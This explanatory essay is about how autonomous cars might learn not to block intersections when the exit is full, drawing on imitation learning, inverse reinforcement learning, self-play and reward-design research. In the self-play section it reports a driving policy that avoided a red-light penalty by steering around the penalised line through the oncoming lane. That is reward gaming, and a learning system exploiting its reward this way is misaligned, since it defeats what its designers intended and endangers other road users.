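With automatic steering, the players lost the habit of taking turns but earned more. When they could send messages, they earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents with manual steering. A company that measured only travel time would have considered the change an improvement.

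The experiment studied people using driver assistance, not robotaxis, and each pair met ten times in a row, which strangers at an intersection rarely do. Shirado and colleagues point out that drivers can still develop local norms with strangers, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which oncoming traffic lets the first car turn left as the light changes. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the research, finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

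Robotaxis could cause a similar change by correctly waiting when the exit is full. If they always leave the intersection clear, human drivers from the side street may learn to turn into the space they leave, a complaint one British driver made about cross traffic. Drivers behind the robotaxis would then have more reason to honk at them for waiting. A classifier trained before the robotaxis arrived would not be affected by the new honks, but one that kept learning could treat them as evidence that waiting was wrong.

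## Learning from human driving, corrections and simulated traffic

A car can learn about intersections without annoying anyone by copying recorded drivers, inferring what those drivers wanted, taking corrections from people, or practising in simulated traffic against copies of itself. Research on these methods has mostly concerned other parts of driving, so we have to work out what a car would learn from them about full exits partly from how the methods operate.

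### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use as one ingredient of a larger method. The program adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{(o,a)} -\log \tau_\phi(a \mid o)$$

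Here *o* is what the driver could observe, *a* is what the driver did, and τ is the probability the policy gives to that action. Training changes φ, the numbers inside the policy.

Suppose the program can't tell apart the 130 situations at the Atlanta intersection where 112 of 130 drivers blocked. The best fit is a policy that enters with probability 112/130, or 0.86. If the car chooses at random with that probability, it blocks as often as the drivers did. If it always takes the most likely action, it drives worse than the people it copied, because it blocks every time.

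If a company deletes the recordings that end with a stranded car and trains its cars to copy the rest, they will still learn from drivers who took a bad risk and got away with it. If drivers enter an intersection with a 40% chance of being stranded, 60% of those recordings remain and look like good driving.

Copying human drivers also teaches a car little about getting out of trouble. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as learning from a fixed and narrow range of human demonstrations. When the car drives itself, small errors take it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Suppose 10,000 recorded crossings include 200 where the exit is full, and careful drivers get stranded in 5% of those. The recordings then contain only ten examples of a driver getting out of a blocked intersection. If the drivers were perfect, there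 would be none. Recordings of the Atlanta drivers would contain plenty, but a car that copied them would also learn to block intersections.

One remedy is DAgger, in which the learner drives and a teacher marks what it should have done in the situations it got into. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a version of this in simulated traffic. The method would give a stranded car the missing examples, if the teacher knew what to do.

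### Inferring what drivers want

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the driving and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft, states the basic requirement. The expert's policy π<sub>E</sub> must earn at least as much under the inferred reward *R* as any other policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

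Infinitely many reward functions meet this requirement. One of them is zero everywhere, since every policy then does equally well.

The difficulty remains even if the program considers only sensible rewards. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a green light with one metre of exit space, a busy side street and a police officer on the corner. At least four motives would explain this, and they lead to different behaviour when one detail of the scene changes:

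| What the driver may want | Side street is empty | Exit space is 6.3 metres | No police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to delay crossing drivers | Enter | Enter | Wait |
| Not to get a ticket | Wait | Enter | Enter |
| To keep every intersection clear | Wait | Enter | Wait |
| To stay far from other vehicles | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The program needs recordings in which the details vary separately, so more recordings of the original scene wouldn't help. In ordinary traffic the details often vary together, because side streets tend to be busy when exits are full. The driver may also have been looking at a phone.

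Modern methods allow for imperfect drivers by assuming that a course of driving becomes more likely as its total reward rises:

$$p(\text{drive} \mid R) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

If 112 drivers enter and 18 wait, the total reward for entering must exceed the reward for waiting by ln(112/18), or about 1.8 points. The program would infer that drivers prefer to enter, even if the 112 had only misjudged the queue, because the formula allows for random mistakes but not for drivers who are consistently too optimistic.

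### A mixture of drivers

The 130 drivers may also have wanted different things. Koev argues that a single reward fitted to a mixture of drivers can be an arbitrary average or favour one group. To test a remedy, Koev trained three simulated experts. The egoistic expert was rewarded only for its own progress, the altruistic one only for its effect on others, and the prosocial one for both equally. A learner then had to infer a reward from equal numbers of demonstrations by each expert.

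Koev's remedy adds a term that pulls the inferred reward *r* towards a target chosen by the designer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \lambda R_\alpha)^2\big], \qquad R_\alpha = \cos\alpha \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\alpha \cdot r_{\text{social}}$$

The angle α works much like the one Schwarting and colleagues used, and λ sets the strength and scale of the pull. The learner still gets its general driving skill from all the demonstrations. Koev tested it at a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights:

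| Target | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Egoistic (0°) | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial (45°) | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The target clearly changed how the car drove, although all four versions drove badly. The altruistic car collided least because it travelled very little. Koev used artificial experts because real recordings don't show what the drivers intended, so the method remains untested on human driving.

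Koev's social term would also fail when the exit is full, because it would reward the car for blocking the intersection. The term adds points when the car is slow in or near the intersection, in proportion to the number of vehicles nearby, and subtracts points when another vehicle loses speed. As the formula is written, a car stranded in the intersection with six vehicles close by would gain 1.2 points a second while blocking them. It wouldn't be penalized for delaying drivers who had already stopped at their red light, because they would have no speed left to lose. An engineer could fix this by counting time lost instead of speed lost, and by adding points only when the car is behind the stop line.

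### Learning from a takeover

When a human takes over from the car, the car can learn both how to act and which situations to avoid. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a person watches the car practise, ready to take the controls. The program marks the human's actions and trains the policy to copy them while also seeking a high reward. It also penalises the situation that led to the takeover, so that the car learns to avoid needing help.

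People take over rarely, so their actions could get lost among the car's own. Wu and colleagues' program therefore gives each human action a priority, and replays actions with a higher priority more often:

$$\text{priority} = |\delta| + \varepsilon + \exp\big[Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{car}})\big]$$

*Q* is the estimated value of an action, δ is the error in that estimate, and ε is a small constant. The last term grows when the human's action has a higher estimated value than the program's own. Wu and colleagues report that their method made learning more than seven times as efficient on their driving task.

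At a full exit, the program's judgement may be wrong. In the earlier example with discounted honks, the program estimated that the car would lose 0.30 points by waiting and 0.08 by entering. If a safety driver brakes at the stop line, the last term is exp(−0.22), or 0.8. Once the program has learned that entering loses 2 points, the term rises to exp(1.7), or 5.5. The program therefore gives the correction the least weight when it would be most useful. Copying the driver's action doesn't depend on *Q*, so the car can still learn that way.

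The timing of the safety driver's intervention also matters. Braking at the stop line identifies the decision to enter the intersection as the mistake. Taking over once the car is stuck leaves the same credit assignment problem as a late honk, but it shows the car how an experienced driver gets out.

Safety drivers can also teach the car to block intersections. Wu and colleagues say people generally step in when the car does something catastrophic or gets stuck in an unproductive routine. A car waiting at a green light for the intersection to clear can look stuck. If an impatient safety driver pulls forward, the program records a human entering a full intersection and penalises the car for waiting. Wu and colleagues warn that low-quality guidance can make the car drive worse, but their priority formula wouldn't identify this guidance as poor if the program already rated entering above waiting.

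Outside a simulator, a takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done next. The safety driver may have braked just before the queue moved.

### Choosing between two drives

People can also give feedback after the drive. A rater watches two drives that start from the same position, one in which the car waits and one in which it enters, and picks the better one. A program then learns to give each drive a score, *R*, that fits the raters' choices, commonly with this formula:

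$$P(\text{wait preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{wait}} - R_{\text{enter}})}}$$

If 90% of raters prefer the car that waits, waiting scores about 2.2 points higher than entering, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The scores can then serve as a reward, so nobody has to specify how much exit space is enough.

The result depends on what the raters see. If each video stops after eight seconds, the waiting car is still sitting at a green light, and the other has driven smoothly into the intersection. Perhaps only 30% of raters would then prefer waiting, so waiting would score about 0.85 points less than entering. A thirty-second video would show the car that entered blocking the crossing drivers at their green light. A video from the car's front camera might not show those drivers, however long it lasted.

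Raters can also score each drive out of ten. This shows how much better one drive is than another, but raters may use the scale differently. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scoring a learning car's behaviour took so much human effort that recent studies had largely stopped doing it. Feedback of this kind has since become familiar through language models. Koev compares the thesis's method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model of people's preferences guides a system trained on mixed data.

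Comparisons suit the stop-line decision better than honks because the raters aren't in a hurry and can consider both streets. But the raters need instructions. A rater thinking of New York's law and one thinking of California's could disagree about a car that follows a slow queue, and the program would learn an average of their judgments.

### Road rules that emerged in simulation

Another possibility is that a rule about exit space would develop by itself if enough learning cars shared a road. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, and found seven familiar behaviours that nobody had programmed. The reward at each step was

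$$r_t = A_t - C_t - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{a_{\max}} - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

*A* is 1 when the car arrives and *C* is 1 when it first collides. The third term penalises abrupt changes in the car's actions. The last term penalises the share of the journey still to go, where *T* is the number of steps in the run.

The cars learned to obey traffic lights, keep to lanes, cross roughly in order of arrival, signal their direction to the car behind, sort themselves into fast and slow lanes, keep a safe distance and slow down near pedestrians. These seven behaviors did not include keeping intersections clear. The cars crossed in order of arrival about 85% of the time. They kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in a set of recordings.

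The experiments also gave that rule little chance to emerge. At the four-way intersection, each car had to reach the road on the opposite side, and new cars appeared as others arrived. If arriving cars left the simulation, as this suggests, no queue would have formed on the exit road. Two of the measures would also be misleading when the exit was full. Pal and colleagues counted a failure of right of way whenever a car arrived first but left after a later one, so a car that correctly waited for exit space while cross traffic went ahead would count as a failure. Their safe distance depends on the difference in speed between two cars, so it is zero for two cars moving slowly at the same speed, however little room there is beyond the intersection.

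Pal and colleagues' reward could still favour waiting, because they set out to maximise the sum of all the cars' rewards. In a 60-second run, a car held up halfway through its journey loses 0.5/60 points a second, so it loses 0.33 points if it waits 40 seconds at the line. If it enters and holds up ten drivers for 15 seconds each, also halfway through their journeys, they lose 1.25 points in total. A car that is certain to be stranded should therefore wait. If it considered only its own reward, it should enter, because the middle of the intersection is a little closer to its destination than the stop line.

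Heavy traffic and poor sensing made the other rules emerge. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated lidar, and Pal and colleagues randomly removed some of its readings. A car alone on the road had no reason to obey the lights, and cars that sensed well could sometimes cross safely on red. With more cars and a quarter or half of the readings missing, the cars relied more on lights and lanes, but they learned poorly when three quarters were missing. A similar experiment with full exit roads and longer runs could test whether the cars start to wait.

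### Self-play on a larger scale

*Self-play* means training a program against copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map, and the same neural network controlled them all. Each road user's reward had random weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The finished policy averaged 17.5 simulated years of driving between incidents and beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks.

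Blocked intersections occurred in this work. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw cars merging in turn, manoeuvring in traffic jams and "resolving occasional gridlocks". But resolving gridlock doesn't show that a car has learned to prevent it, since a car that often causes gridlock can get good at resolving it through practice. Their summary of the reward covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly, but has no separate item for leaving an intersection clear.

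The benchmarks don't show whether a policy avoids blocking intersections either. In CARLA, gridlock caused by the benchmark's own traffic accounted for 33% of the faults recorded against the policy. That figure reflects how often the car got caught in gridlock, but not whether it left the intersection clear for others. The other two benchmarks use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds, too short to show a harm that occurs twenty seconds after the car enters the intersection. One of these two, nuPlan, also ignores red-light violations and strongly rewards forward progress.

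There is also reason to expect self-play to teach blocking, because each car in Gigaflow optimises its own performance. In the earlier stop-line example, a car certain to be stranded saved 40 seconds by entering and delayed others by 600 vehicle-seconds. If every car did this, each would lose an average of 15 seconds for every second it saved. They would all be better off if they all waited, but a single car that started to wait would only lose time. Random weights don't change this unless one of them applies to other people's delay.

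In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the Gigaflow results on a smaller scale and looked more closely at which rules emerge. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car, and built test scenes for three rules. In 127 of 128 scenes, the car moved into the correct lane before turning. They treated stop lines as give-way lines. The car never collided in the 63 stop-line scenes, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one scene. At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes.

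The lane rule helps the car that obeys it, since a car in the wrong lane may miss its turn, while giving way at a line mostly helps others. Waiting for exit space is more like giving way, so these results suggest that cars wouldn't reliably learn it, although Sisask and colleagues didn't test it. Their traffic lights also changed at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds, so a car trained with them couldn't learn when the cross traffic was about to get a green light.

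Two of the faults they found are relevant to full exits. The policy often left its route when stopped vehicles blocked the way ahead. In one case it began a right turn, then went back to the main road. A car that left its route at a full exit might keep the intersection clear, but it would take its passengers the wrong way. The policy also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The penalty applied only to crossing a line drawn over the car's own lane, so the car sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they examined. A penalty for crossing the stop line without exit space could have the same loophole.

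### A small amount of human data

Self-play can produce cars that drive well among themselves but badly among people. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using such cars on real roads, and uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car trained only to arrive safely might learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Their remedy starts with a policy that copies a small amount of human driving. They then train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the copy:

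$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The last term measures how much the new policy π differs from the copy τ in the situations π encounters. The self-play reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play reduced the share of test scenes in which the car caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Adding more made little difference, with 0.6% for three hours and 0.8% for thirty hours. Imitation alone gave 12.5% with the same 30 minutes and 1.6% with 52 days of data. The car trained with both self-play and human driving left the road slightly more often than the car trained by self-play alone. In one example, the self-play car squeezed through narrow gaps, while the car also trained on human driving waited for others to pass.

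This patience probably wouldn't extend to full exits. The recordings are nine-second clips, so 30 minutes is only about 200 clips, and few are likely to show a full exit. If a driver enters at the start of a clip and gets stranded, the clip would end before the cross traffic gets a green light, so it wouldn't show the driver blocking anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues also don't list the colour of traffic lights among the inputs.

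If the clips did show full exits, the penalty would pull the car towards whatever those drivers did. Suppose the copy enters with probability 0.86, like the Atlanta drivers. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty would be about 2.2 for a new policy that waits 95% of the time, but only 0.06 for one that enters 95% of the time. *TerraZero* (2026) raises a broader form of this objection to an earlier method of the same kind, which it describes as tying behaviour to the recorded demonstrations instead of letting self-play explore beyond them. The car would need that exploration at an intersection where people drive badly.

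The test also can't measure the delay that a car stranded in an intersection would cause, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Crossing vehicles would drive into it instead of queuing, and a count of collisions the car caused might not include those. Measuring the delay would require simulated drivers who react to the car.

### Rewarding predictability

A social term can also go into the last stage of training, after a model has learned to drive. Cole's master's thesis from Maryland, *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination* (2026), does this with Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes a chain of reasoning before it plans a path. The thesis addresses a standoff in which four cars arrive at the same time at an intersection without traffic lights, and each waits for the others. Unlike in gridlock, the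 intersection is empty, but the cars are too cautious to use it.

Cole's social term rewards the car for doing what its neighbours would expect:

$$r_{\text{social}} = -\frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \big\lVert o'_j - f(o_j, a) \big\rVert$$

*N* is the set of neighbouring vehicles, and *o<sub>j</sub>* is what the car and neighbour *j* can both observe. The function *f* predicts what they will observe next, given the car's action *a*, and *o′<sub>j</sub>* is what they actually observe. In training, the model produces a group of possible drives for the same scene, and those that score above the group's average are favoured. A car that sets off early and steadily should score better than one that hesitates, and the others can then give way with confidence. The thesis's abstract describes the benchmark results as still pending, so we don't yet know whether the term prevents standoffs.

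When the exit is full, a car could block the intersection by being predictable. Suppose the prediction comes from drivers like those in Atlanta, who enter 86% of the time and move 20 metres when they do, for an average of about 17 metres. A car that waits is then 17 metres from where its neighbours expect it, while a car that enters is only 3 metres away. Cole's predictor also receives the car's own action, which should reduce the difference, but surrounding drivers don't have that information.

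## Why the expectation is never fully stated

The core of the rule is a single sentence in a statute, so a programmer could write it into the car. The car would then have little need to learn the core from misleading honks or from human drivers who block intersections themselves. A fixed check for exit space would work from the first day and stop the car from copying the Atlanta drivers. But the programmer would soon have to add exceptions.

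### Four exceptions

Suppose a car is waiting at a green light because its exit is full, and a police officer in the intersection waves it forward. An officer's signals generally override the ordinary rules, so the programmer adds "unless an officer waves the car on" to the rule. The car then has to tell an officer from a construction worker, and a wave meant for it from one meant for the next lane. Programmers have no formula for either, so the car has to learn both from examples.

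An ambulance coming up behind is a harder case. Moving forward lets it past if there is room to pull aside in the intersection, but if other cars are already stranded there, moving forward may block the only gap the ambulance could have used. The simple exception "unless an ambulance is behind" would be wrong in the second case.

When the traffic signal fails, the stop-line calculation no longer works, because cross traffic never gets a green. Drivers take turns instead, so a car stopped in the intersection blocks somebody almost immediately.

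The last exception is the creeping queue, where far fewer cars get through if each one always waits for exit space before entering the intersection. To do better, the car has to forecast the queue using data about how queues move.

Gaps like these exist throughout driving. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing lanes in a jam. The law forbids a collision but doesn't specify how a driver should get others to make room. Strict obedience can also confuse people. If a car always waits three seconds at a stop sign, they may wonder why it isn't moving. Wang and colleagues think a car should understand the norms of the drivers around it, though they don't recommend breaking the law.

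Writing exceptions also takes a lot of work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes putting traffic law into formal logic as labour-intensive, hard to scale and costly to maintain. A company could sensibly program the core of the expectation and let the car learn the rest. The car would still need some way to handle cases that neither the programmer nor the training data covered.

### An incomplete contract

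Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what an employee earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't check some of the facts that matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so a designer should expect gaps even after careful work. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a reward for every possible pair of input and output.

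Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps with shared norms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker is paid only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

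A new taxi driver is in the same position as the worker. Her employer might tell her only to get passengers to their destinations quickly and safely. She would still try not to block a busy street, because she would expect a fine, angry honks or a complaint to her boss. A self-driving car rewarded only for speed and safety has none of these reasons to keep the street clear. As a substitute, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest reducing the car's reward whenever it predicts that the community would judge its action wrongful. The classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues trained on sanctions could make this prediction.

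When the exit is full, though, the community disagrees, because the driver behind wants the car to enter the intersection and the crossing drivers want it to wait. People with a contract dispute can go to court, and Judge Harberson filled a gap of this kind when he decided that a slow queue had not "stopped". But he ruled long after Horowitz had left the intersection, and a car at the stop line has only a few seconds to decide whether to enter.

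The right way to fill a gap also depends on the circumstances. Keeping an intersection clear can matter less when an ambulance needs the space. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. They therefore want machines to predict what a community will sanction in a given case, instead of storing a list of its norms. This is a research proposal that they didn't test.

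They also draw a more practical lesson from economics. If a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers may neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a car for speed but not for accommodating other drivers. The best reward for speed may then be lower than the true value of the time saved.

In the earlier stop-line example, the threshold for entering was 40/600, or 0.07. For a car that can see only six of the twenty crossing vehicles, it rises to 40/180, or 0.22. If the designer gave waiting 30% of its real weight, the threshold would be 12/180, or 0.07 again. But the car would then be too patient wherever it could see all the traffic.

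### What the designer had in mind

A car could treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer whose robot has to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward that works well on both, but doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. Her reward is good evidence of what she wants on grass and dirt, but it provides no evidence of what she wants on lava.

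Their method estimates how likely each possible true reward is, given the one she wrote:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here *w* is a list of weights for a possible true reward, such as the penalty for each second on grass. *w̃* is the written reward, and *M̃* is the set of situations she designed it for. *φ̃* describes how the robot behaves in those situations when it follows the written reward, such as how many seconds it spends on grass. β is larger when she is assumed to be better at writing rewards, and *Z* adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. If there is no lava in *M̃*, the robot never spends time on lava there, so every possible penalty for lava fits equally well.

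The robot then plans cautiously, choosing the path that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious one mostly avoided it. Every method did worse when the robot first had to sort the terrain into the types the designer knew about, because it could mistake lava for the target.

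A full exit could be a self-driving car's equivalent of the lava. Suppose a designer tests a car only on streets with clear exits, and her reward has no penalty for being stranded. A penalty of 600 would have produced the same driving on those streets, so the car can't rule out that she would want one. At its first full exit, waiting lowers the expected reward by 40 with or without the penalty, while entering might lower it by 600 times the chance of being stranded. A cautious car therefore waits whenever that chance is above about 0.07, even though the reward it was given doesn't penalize being stranded.

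But the designer never saw the car sit through a green light either. If the car also considers a reward function that gives sitting through a green light a penalty of 1,000, the worst case for waiting becomes worse than the worst case for entering, and the car enters the intersection even when it is certain to be stranded there. Caution about unfamiliar situations helps only if the car has a familiar option to fall back on.

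Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. A car can't do that at the stop line, but it could save the recording and ask later. The researchers' method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the rewards it considers. If none of those rewards counts other people's time, the car can't infer that their time matters.

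### A gap in the queue

People's preferences also leave traces in the world. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) put a simulated robot in a room where a person, Alice, had been walking. An unbroken vase stood in the middle. Alice could easily have broken it by walking through it, so the robot could infer that she had taken care not to.

The program considers every history that could have led to the present state and adds up how likely each one is:

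$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The program takes the state the robot finds, *s*₀, and picks the set of preferences, θ, that makes that state most likely. In one room it learned to avoid the vase, and in another it learned to gather apples because it found some in a basket.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have stayed unbroken whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked through it. The researchers designed this room to show that limit. A later version that uses neural networks, described in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), behaves the same way.

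An empty intersection at five in the morning, like the distant vase, gives no evidence of a norm, because it would be empty whatever drivers thought about blocking. An empty intersection does give evidence when the exit beyond it is full and a line of cars is waiting at a green light. Perhaps 95% of such moments would show a clear intersection if drivers cared about blocking, compared with about 14% if they behaved like the drivers at the Atlanta crossing, where only 18 of 130 held back. A single photograph of a clear intersection in these conditions is therefore about seven times as likely if drivers care, and the car can get this evidence without a recording of anyone driving.

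Most photographs of the Atlanta crossing would show cars blocking it, and the program could infer that drivers liked it blocked. Shah and colleagues' robot made a similar but milder mistake. Because Alice's likely routes crossed carpets, it inferred that she slightly liked standing on them.

Shah and colleagues also gave their program a complete model of how its world worked and chose by hand which features it should consider. For traffic, this would mean giving the program a model of how queues form and including "cars inside the intersection" among the features. The inferred preferences also usually favour leaving things as they are, while the robot's task requires changing something. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the task reward, but a car that gave the inferred part too much weight might never leave the stop line.

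### Fire stations, railways and crosswalks

A driver who understands why intersections should stay clear will also leave room outside a fire station. Whether a car does so depends on what exactly it learned. Suppose its training came from busy intersections with a painted grid, a queue on the far side and crossing drivers in plain view. At least five lessons fit that experience equally well, but they lead to different behavior elsewhere:

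| What the car learned not to do | Fire station exit, doors closed | Level crossing, no train in sight | Crosswalk, people waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a painted grid | Clear only if painted | Clear only if painted | Blocked |
| Stop in front of vehicles it can see waiting | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stop in front of anyone it can see waiting | Blocked | Blocked | Clear |
| Stop where other drivers leave a gap | Clear if others do | Clear if others do | Clear if others do |
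| Stop where someone may need to cross before it can move | Clear | Clear | Clear |

More practice at the same intersections wouldn't show which lesson the car had learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a similar test for a robot with two sensors. The sensors always agreed during training, but in the test one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. The cautious robot went only where both sensors detected the target. A cautious car could similarly stay off any place with either a painted grid or crossing traffic, but that wouldn't help outside a fire station with no painted grid and its doors closed.

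The last lesson in the table is the one we want, but a car could apply it too widely. Someone may need to cross at any driveway, but a car that left a gap at each one would make the queue much longer. The car has to consider both how likely someone is to need the space and how much harm it would do by blocking it.

Delay is a bad measure of that harm. Suppose that leaving a gap delays the drivers behind by 5 vehicle-seconds, and that the car would otherwise stand in the way for 30 seconds. At a fire station with five calls a day, the chance that an engine would need the exit during that time is about 0.17%. If the engine lost 30 seconds, the expected delay from blocking the exit would be 0.05 vehicle-seconds, so a car that minimized delay would block it. At a level crossing with ten trains a day, the chance of a train is about 0.35%. Even if the car counted a train as 600 vehicle-seconds,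 like a blocked street, the expected delay would be about 2 vehicle-seconds, and the car would stop on the tracks.

A driver doesn't stop on railway tracks because a train could hit the car, and keeps a fire station's exit clear because someone's house may be burning. A car trained to avoid causing delay at intersections could drive perfectly there without learning either reason. Engineers could mark railways and fire stations on the map and forbid stopping there, which would be much safer than relying on the car to generalize correctly from its training, but the map won't show a temporary ambulance post at a street festival.

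### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on statutes, driving handbooks and many complaints about other drivers, so they might supply the background knowledge that a reward leaves out, but researchers have mostly tested them on the written rules.

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents a test based on the official driver's handbooks of all fifty American states and Washington, D.C. It has 26,000 written questions and many more with pictures. The models did well on the basic rules but poorly on numbers and right of way at intersections. Extra training on the questions improved their answers, and showing them relevant handbook passages or asking them to reason step by step also tended to help. Some of the best performers on the written questions were small models that newer versions have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence of how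 well the best models would do now.

When the light is green but the exit from the intersection is full, a driver has to consider the light and the queue together, so knowing each rule separately isn't enough. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can interpret pictures, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions cover five countries and have five levels, from a single rule to two rules that conflict. Accuracy fell as the levels rose, and fell most when rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers who answered a sample from every level got over 98% right.

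When an ambulance is behind a car at a full exit, one rule obliges the car to make way and another forbids it to enter the intersection. The hardest level tests this kind of conflict. A full exit alone doesn't meet Ma and colleagues' definition of a conflict, because a green light permits a driver to go but doesn't oblige them to, although drivers who honk at a waiting car seem to treat it as an obligation.

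Ma and colleagues also found that training a driving model on their questions made its planned paths 17.3% more accurate. In such tests, accuracy usually means closeness to the path a human driver took. At the Atlanta intersections, a more accurate path by that measure would often block the cross street.

On the road, the model has to detect that a rule applies without being given four answers to choose from. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports that language models often retrieve irrelevant laws or miss relevant ones. A model that searched Chinese traffic law for "green light" might retrieve the permission to go and miss the rule about traffic jams. The paper's method describes the scene in a structured form and then matches laws to it. On 5,897 scenarios, this improved the matching by 29.1% and the accuracy of the resulting prohibitions by 38.2%. The researchers also built a monitor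 that checks a car's compliance as it drives.

Language models can also help programmers write the rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes using them to translate traffic laws into formal logic and to separate legal requirements from safety advice. Separating the two matters at British box junctions, where the Highway Code's advice is stricter than the regulations.

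None of these tests covers the unwritten part of the expectation, such as how long drivers in a particular town will put up with a car that waits. The text that language models are trained on covers this largely through complaints, so a model may be more useful for suggesting possible norms than for deciding which ones hold. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had to choose from rules somebody listed in advance. A language model could write such a list for driving, and the car could then check it against what local drivers do.

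### Other cities

Even where the law is clear, local drivers may follow a different rule. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet self-driving cars in virtual reality. The intersections had yield signs but no traffic lights, much like an intersection where the signal has failed. Under New York's driver's manual, when two cars arrive there together from different streets, the driver on the left should give way. Only 4 of the 50 drivers mentioned this rule when asked how they decide, while 46 mentioned who arrived first and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning.

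Each driver met three kinds of self-driving car. One approached slowly and steadily, one never gave way, and one decided when to go using a neural network trained on earlier encounters between human drivers. Drivers rated the trained car most familiar, at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the car that never gave way and 7.3 for the slow one. They also found it the least stressful. The slow car made them hesitate most, because they couldn't tell whether it would stop. A car that creeps up to the stop line when the exit is full might confuse people in the same way.

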